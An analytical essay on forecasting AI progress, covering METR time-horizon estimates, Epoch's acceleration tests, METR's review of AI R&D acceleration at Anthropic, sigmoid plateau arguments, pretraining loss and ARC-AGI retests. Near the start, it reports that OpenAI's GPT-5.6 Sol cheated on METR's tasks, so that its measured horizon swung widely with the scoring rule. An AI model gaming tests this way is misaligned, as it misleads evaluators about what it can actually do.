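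These errors matter less for a forecast than their size suggests. When a quantity doubles every 131 days, the 40% cut to Opus 4.6's estimate amounts to about three months of progress. An error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope, and METR relies mostly on estimated human times for the longest tasks.

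Cheating has since made the problem worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Tabbit (2026) lists a third treatment of cheating that gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work, so the measurement puts almost no upper limit on the model's capability.

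METR has kept testing new models, and its *Updates* list an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But the public chart ends with Mythos in May, as Nguyen and Fithian noted in October. The trend line therefore includes no data on models from the second half of 2026, and a forecaster who uses it now is extrapolating by more than half a year.

Other test sets have the same problem. A separate project, *Think Fast*, estimates the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, using data up to April 2026, was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and could not be more precise because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. Even the low end of that range is about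 twice the 7 minutes forecast for 2028, so the forecast was much too slow.

### The statistical reanalysis and other objections

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data by comparing a baseline, METR's formula with one slope for all systems, with two more flexible models. The flexible models use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together.

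Model 1 replaces the logarithm of human time with a curve f that can take any smooth shape so long as it never falls:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t).

Here α is the AI's ability, and β and f are the same for every AI. Model 2 also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, which is f(log₂ t) plus one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. It also allows repeated runs of one task to agree more often than independent runs would, as they do in METR's data.

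To compare the models, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12, mostly because they made better predictions for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the three models give nearly the same predictions.

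The improvement comes from a flat stretch in f. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in a system can extend its horizon across that whole range. As a result, some horizons from the GPT-4 era move outside METR's original 95% intervals. Outside the flat stretch, f is close to a straight line, and human time predicts difficulty well over the suite as a whole.

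The reanalysis also supports the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from Model 2 and compared them with METR's published horizons, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight line therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are off. This is enough to judge whether models are improving steadily, but it is less useful for working out what a 60-hour horizon would mean, because f could turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks to test it.

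Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are realistic and the human times meaningful, which Witkin disputes. METR partly agrees with Witkin. Its tasks are cleaner than paid work, and agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's estimate of the noise in human times also partly answers the criticism. Errors of a factor of three or four are large, but the horizons in the table grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which no plausible timing error could produce.

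METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, which is a fairly good answer to Marcus's complaint about the 50% threshold. The choice of threshold affects the level but not the pace. METR expects the same at higher reliability but hasn't measured it. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result badly. A team that wants to let an agent change a live payment system unattended therefore has no trend line for the reliability it needs.

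The complaint that the chart covers only software is harder to answer. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, how long a task takes a human is also a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed, so the horizon's doubling time is of little use for forecasting. Nguyen and Fithian give video understanding as an example, and cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

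### Epoch's test for acceleration

A steeper line since 2023 than since 2019 suggests that progress has sped up, but METR's chart is one measure with few points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) asked the question of four:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

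Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is years since the first observation, and the other quantities are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet | Pace may change once |
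| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Acceleration, stronger for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

Because Epoch took the logarithm of METR's horizons first, a straight line on that measure already means exponential growth in hours.

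A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted new data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date and predicted the scores of models released in the next six months, a horizon it had chosen in advance. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. It measured error by root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. Epoch prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

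Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before answering, brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study does not establish whether progress has settled at a new constant pace or is still speeding up.

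On Epoch AI's raw index, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130. GPT-5, released 14 months later, scores 150. GPT-4's score could be as low as 121, but even then the second gain is more than twice the first, over a slightly shorter time.

Nobody could have drawn the winning curve's second line in mid-2024, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September. The split predicts well once the new kind of model exists, but it can't predict the next such change. A forecaster who had extended the old line from early 2024 would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years.

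WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. There could also be too little data to show an acceleration, since the benchmark covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the general acceleration extends to an unusual task.

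### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Public benchmarks cover only the models that companies release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys. They also carried out about 15 interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

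Scores on Anthropic's AECI have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the report behind this estimate as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it. METR judges overall, using more evidence than the AECI, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

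METR had reasons to expect less. According to its summary of the report, research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would require a notable increase in something else. METR's team still disagreed after seeing the evidence, though most people on the project came to accept a doubling.

This is a second acceleration, not confirmation of Epoch's, because Epoch compared reasoning models with their predecessors, and the first reasoning models appeared early in METR's baseline period. METR's result also depends heavily on models the public has never used. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and that the figure rose when METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October,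 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

### What is driving the speed-up

Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, a pace of 1.9 would be about 1.2 without that help. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff said that AI mainly assists researchers and does little important work entirely by itself. In informal polls, they rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence,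 partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The economists Imas and Garicano have pointed to spending as an explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that the computing power used in training did not start to grow faster, which rules out one version of this explanation. But a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and new training tasks, and METR's summary lists causes other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic had more to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

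The two explanations partly overlap, because running thousands of AI assistants costs money, but they imply different forecasts. If the speed-up comes mainly from a growing budget, it should fade when the budget stops growing so fast. If it comes from better AI assistants, each new model can help build the next one sooner, and the pace could rise further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

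Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also refused a few requests for data. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help others go faster. The public version includes the AECI estimate, so outsiders can assess whether there is an acceleration more easily than they can assess its cause.

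METR has some independence from Anthropic. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. KSL reports that METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration. That makes it less likely that METR simply adopted Anthropic's view, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

### Gains where answers are easy to check

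Most of the measured acceleration comes from tasks with answers that a program can verify. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers have prioritized these fields, and they can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, with automatic rewards for correct answers. METR says its own figure may be too high because the AECI focuses on verifiable tasks and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also gives reasons the figure may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again and that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

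Passing an automatic check is also easier than doing acceptable work. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

Fixing the payment fault is a programming task, which suggests it could benefit from the faster pace, but it resembles the tasks that have improved fastest only if the team can reproduce the fault reliably. The fault is intermittent, so one passing test proves little, and the team may need hundreds of runs to confirm a repair. Even if the fault is reproducible, dividing the 13-month wait by 1.9 to get seven months would count some of the acceleration twice, because the 129-day doubling time already includes models released after October 2025.

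## Curve fits and input limits that point to a plateau

All the waiting times so far depend on continued growth. If growth levels off before the payment fault becomes solvable, the team could shelve its agent for years and gain nothing. Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that growth may level off soon.

### The Wharton sigmoid

The researchers took the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted a single sigmoid to their 50% time horizons:

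h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steeply and when the curve rises. METR's original paper reported that a sigmoid would put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, five months before the newest model in the data came out.

A curve by itself gives no reason for growth to stop, so they also propose a mechanism:

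h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)).

The term b is the capability of the base model, and r is the contribution of reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid. The two multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly improves its results. In the fitted version, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, more data and larger models drove progress until they became too expensive. Reasoning then became the main driver, and it improved very fast because new technologies usually do.

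The paper's theorem covers a simplified case in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows at a falling rate between the first and the last, and then levels off, because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. With three factors, the total rate falls from about 3 units to 2, then 1, then 0, as each factor levels off. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell how many factors are left. Growth lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new ones.

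In the theorem the growth rate can only fall, but METR's measurements show it rising since 2023. The fitted model can fit a rise because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning model appears. Another new technique could therefore produce another rise, which the model can't predict. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is.

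The paper's abstract says that the data do not support exponential growth, but the body is more cautious. It acknowledges that data alone cannot rule out either view, and says the paper aims to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to replace them with a rigorous forecast.

### Why errors in hours give a different answer

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The simple Wharton sigmoid fit instead minimises the squared error in the horizon itself, and this choice largely determines which models influence the curve.

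Suppose a curve overestimates a three-hour horizon by 20%, or 36 minutes, and predicts 24 seconds for a model whose horizon is really four minutes. The second prediction is wrong by a factor of ten, but by only 3.6 minutes. The first error counts 100 times as much as the second if errors are squared in minutes, while the second counts about 160 times as much as the first if they are squared in logarithms. Models from before 2024 therefore have almost no effect on a fit in hours. The fit depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise by similar numbers of minutes from one release to the next, which looks like the middle of a sigmoid.

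Fitting the logarithm of the time horizon suits these data better than fitting the horizon in hours, because METR's measurement errors grow with the horizon. GPT-4's horizon is measured in minutes and GPT-5's in hours, but for both models the upper end of METR's uncertainty interval is about four times the lower end. A fit in hours assumes that both measurements have the same error in minutes.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the simple sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. These are in-sample errors, calculated on the same data used to fit the curves. A sigmoid with a very distant inflection point is practically an exponential, so the best sigmoid can never fit that data worse than the best exponential by the same measure. METR also did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes.

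Another result in the paper shows how little we can learn from these scores. When both base capability and reasoning grow exponentially, the error is 2,875, eight times that of METR's curve, even though this version could nearly match METR's curve if its reasoning term were set to zero. The error is so large because the researchers fitted this version to passes and failures on individual tasks but scored it on horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say that future models should settle the matter.

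### How later models compared with the fit

A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The simple fit puts that point in June 2025, when the best horizons lay between o3's 2 hours and GPT-5's 3.6 hours on METR's January scale, so it implies a ceiling of very roughly four to seven hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Lee points out that this was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that result alone was not decisive. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, above the entire range of implied ceilings.

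The two-part model has been tested less directly, because its projection stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and METR's public chart ends before the projection flattens. But a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5 gives about eight hours for April 2026, and METR reports at least 16 hours for Mythos, so both the two-part model and the long-run exponential were too low by spring.

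Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, puts the Wharton paper first in a "hall of fame" of sigmoids that people saw too early. The list also includes United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out, and solar power forecasts that, year after year, showed installations levelling off. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that it will end at the moment someone analyses it.

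These examples show that people call plateaus too early, but Alexander picked calls that had failed, so they cannot show how often such calls are wrong. The same essay also has a good example of a real plateau. Aircraft engines improved through three or four generations, with a better one taking over when the old one reached its limit, much as in the Wharton model. The last generation topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and the speed record has stood since then because nobody wanted to pay for a successor.

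### Why early data cannot locate a turning point

The Wharton researchers were right that a clean exponential is weak evidence against a coming plateau. The table shows an invented time horizon, in hours, that at first doubles every six months. It keeps growing exponentially in one column and follows sigmoids with different ceilings in the other two.

| Month | Exponential | Ceiling of 400 hours | Ceiling of 40 hours |
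|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| 36 | 64 | 55 | 25 |
| 48 | 256 | 156 | 35 |

At month 18 the lowest curve is only a sixth below the exponential, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for any one model. Yet the two inflection points are 20 months apart, at about months 32 and 52. Even at its inflection point, a sigmoid is still half as high as the exponential it resembled at first.

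A ceiling matters more for a failed task the further the task is out of reach. For an agent at month 18, a task that needs one more doubling of the horizon is 6 months away with no ceiling and 8 months away with the low ceiling of 40 hours. A task that needs three doublings is 18 months away with no ceiling and 19 months away with the high ceiling, but the agent never reaches it with the low ceiling. The payment fault needs three doublings on the curve for a task of typical difficulty.

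Epidemiologists face the same difficulty. In the standard model of an epidemic, early growth depends on how fast infected people pass on the disease and how fast they recover. New cases peak when susceptible people run short, but the first weeks of case counts contain almost no information about how many susceptible people there are. An outbreak that can reach ten thousand people starts out looking like one that can reach ten million. Forecasters need outside information, such as surveys of immunity, to predict when cases will peak, and even then the peak can shift if people change their behaviour.

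Alexander also concludes that the best way to predict when a trend will turn is to understand the process behind it. He falls back on Lindy's law only when nobody understands that process. Under Lindy's law, a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

Sudden accelerations are just as hard to identify. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores in several ways. METR had drawn a 1.9-fold acceleration, but a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the points quite well.

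### A plateau that did happen

Pretraining stalled for nearly three years while overall capability kept rising. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how a model's loss is calculated. The model assigns a probability to each correct next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%.

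After that, the loss barely changed. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. Their AECI scores rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. The loss measures only the base model, so reasoning training could raise capability this much without changing the loss. GPT-4.5, a larger base model without reasoning training, had a lower loss of 0.876 but an AECI of only 137. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, even GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a loss close to GPT-4's.

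Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But a forecaster who had seen only the loss would have concluded in 2025 that AI had stopped improving. The Wharton model describes this period well, with base models levelling off and reasoning becoming the main source of progress. However, in the model, that plateau is permanent unless someone makes a major breakthrough, and in 2026 the loss fell steeply. By the time OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics, the loss was about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47%.

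For METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI had listed, leaving out one internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

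The newer rate is based on less than a year of data. The older rate is an average over both a drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a long flat stretch, so the factor of seven between the two rates is partly due to how unusual that flat stretch was. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year on average.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user argues that METR should have treated a catch-up as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a base model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Pachocki similarly attributes the progress mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI automation. A catch-up would not continue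 at the same speed, so extending the steep line far into 2027 is risky.

Some of the pattern may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI has said that the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model predicts the text equally well. That could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3.

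Results from other companies make it less likely that the recent fall is an artefact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, splitting the text the same way, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

The loss must eventually level off again, because no model can predict text perfectly. OpenAI does not know where the floor is. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so a future plateau in loss would not necessarily mean that capability had stopped rising.

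### Computing power, data and cost

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, attributes the stall in pretraining to physical and economic causes. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the computing power of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have needed 10²⁷ operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 suitable chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of that size would use about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments, and reasoning training offered a cheaper way to improve its models. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor.

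The old pattern is very hard to keep up. Training a model 100 times larger every two years takes a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years takes a nearly fivefold annual increase, which might be feasible.

Even so, computing power does not seem to have held back the models of 2026 as much as these figures suggest. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Anthropic made rapid progress with less than a tenth of the computation GPT-5 would have used under the old pattern, which leaves room for larger runs. OpenAI's published losses are harder to interpret. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training computation, since a fall that came mostly from larger runs will slow when growth in computation slows, whereas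 better methods can lower the loss with the same amount of computation.

Reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale up as its share of training computation grows. When it uses 1% of the computation for training a model, a company can increase it tenfold and use only 9% more computation overall. When it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Early gains from reasoning training may therefore have required unusually little extra computation. The Wharton argument is most convincing here because it does not depend on a fitted curve.

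Text for pretraining and checkable tasks for reinforcement learning may also run short. Alexander points out that researchers have kept inventing ways to generate data when existing sources run out, and that nobody knows how long they can continue. A shortage of checkable tasks would affect the payment team directly if the next model got little practice on intermittent faults.

Long agent runs make a model more expensive to use. If the cost of a run doubles as often as the time horizon, the agent's cost relative to the person it replaces stays the same. If cost doubles faster, that relative cost rises as tasks get longer, and progress could stall commercially before it stalls technically. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent gains do not depend on such spending. A comment on the post suggests testing this by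 comparing the two doubling times. The payment team can make a similar check by comparing the cost per successful repair, including failed runs, with the cost of an engineer's day.

### Growth from AI-assisted research

AI systems that help with research could offset these limits. Suppose a doubling of capability takes four months, and each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before but makes research twice as fast. The next two doublings then take 3 and 2.25 months. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next two take 5 and 6.25 months, and progress slows even though AI speeds up research more with each doubling.

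In the faster case, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 16 months. That is impossible, so something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, would have to limit growth. Feedback can therefore delay a plateau and make growth much steeper beforehand, but it cannot prevent the plateau.

The evidence on how strong the feedback is is mixed. METR's estimate that AI could account for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration and its finding of no major bottleneck for the following year both suggest strong feedback. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports the 80% estimate. In a separate note, METR's Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that each contributor merges eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make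 individual researchers more than twice as productive.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace just once. Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation supports the case for a plateau, since a company gets that boost only once. It conflicts with METR's attribution, but METR calls its own 80% figure very uncertain.

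Direct tests of AI research ability showed modest results earlier in 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest. Human volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost them around $2,500 in labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no real improvement, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. AI was cheaper than human labour only for budgets up to a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The test started from highly optimised code, where gains are hard to find, and newer models may well do better.

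Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI's models went quickly from little success to a run of major results. He also notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take computing time as well as ideas. But deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple improvements for years, and a model could find those without enormous resources.

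Developers may also slow down on purpose. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify the original date. The same article says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. A delay that long adds about as much to the payment team's wait as the time horizon takes to double once, even if the model that can repair the fault already exists.

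## What happened when failed tasks were tested again

The team can extend a curve to guess when the payment fault will become solvable. It can also look at how later models did on other hard tasks that the best models once failed. The table gives early and later scores for some of the best-known cases.

| Task | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld planning puzzles | about 34% (GPT-4, 2023) | 98% (o1-preview, September 2024) | about 16 |
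| Olympiad proofs | under 5% for most models, 25% for the best (US exam, spring 2025) | gold-medal standard (international exam, July 2025) | about 4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 8 |
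| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | no score at launch | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 8 since launch |

The ARC Prize Foundation makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require no specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as noise, so o3's 3% was effectively a complete failure. The later score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

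FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported an early score that amounts to three problems out of 48. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the later score to 98%, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives the exact figure.

The olympiad row compares two different exams. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports expert grades of full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Four months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those models had not been released to the public, which may explain some of the gain.

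In Blocksworld, an old planning puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that o1-preview had almost mastered the standard problems. But it solved only 53% of problems in which unrelated words replaced the action names, and 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. A model can still fail at a slightly different version of a task that a table like this one shows as solved.

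The scores between those dates show that a single retest can mislead. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% the following July. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more abruptly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in spring 2026, no better than the models at launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, remarked half-seriously that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in early September. A team that retested with GPT-5.5 and then gave up would have stopped about five months before that result.

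A newer model won't necessarily do better either. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, though it scored 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. If the payment team has to use a small or open model, it may wait much longer than the table suggests.

### What moved the ARC-AGI-3 score

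ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls and the aim for themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as

score = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needs and a is the number the AI takes. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the opening level carries one-fifteenth of the weight, so a model that finished only that level, with four times the human number of actions, would score 0.4%. The launch scores could therefore hide some early progress.

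The scoring rule explains less of the later jump than one might expect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that figures out how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even on games that AI could finish. Within six months, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels with the adapted set-up.

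Test results also depend on the software around the model. In July 2026 OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The benchmark's official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a team that wants a working product should use whatever settings work best.

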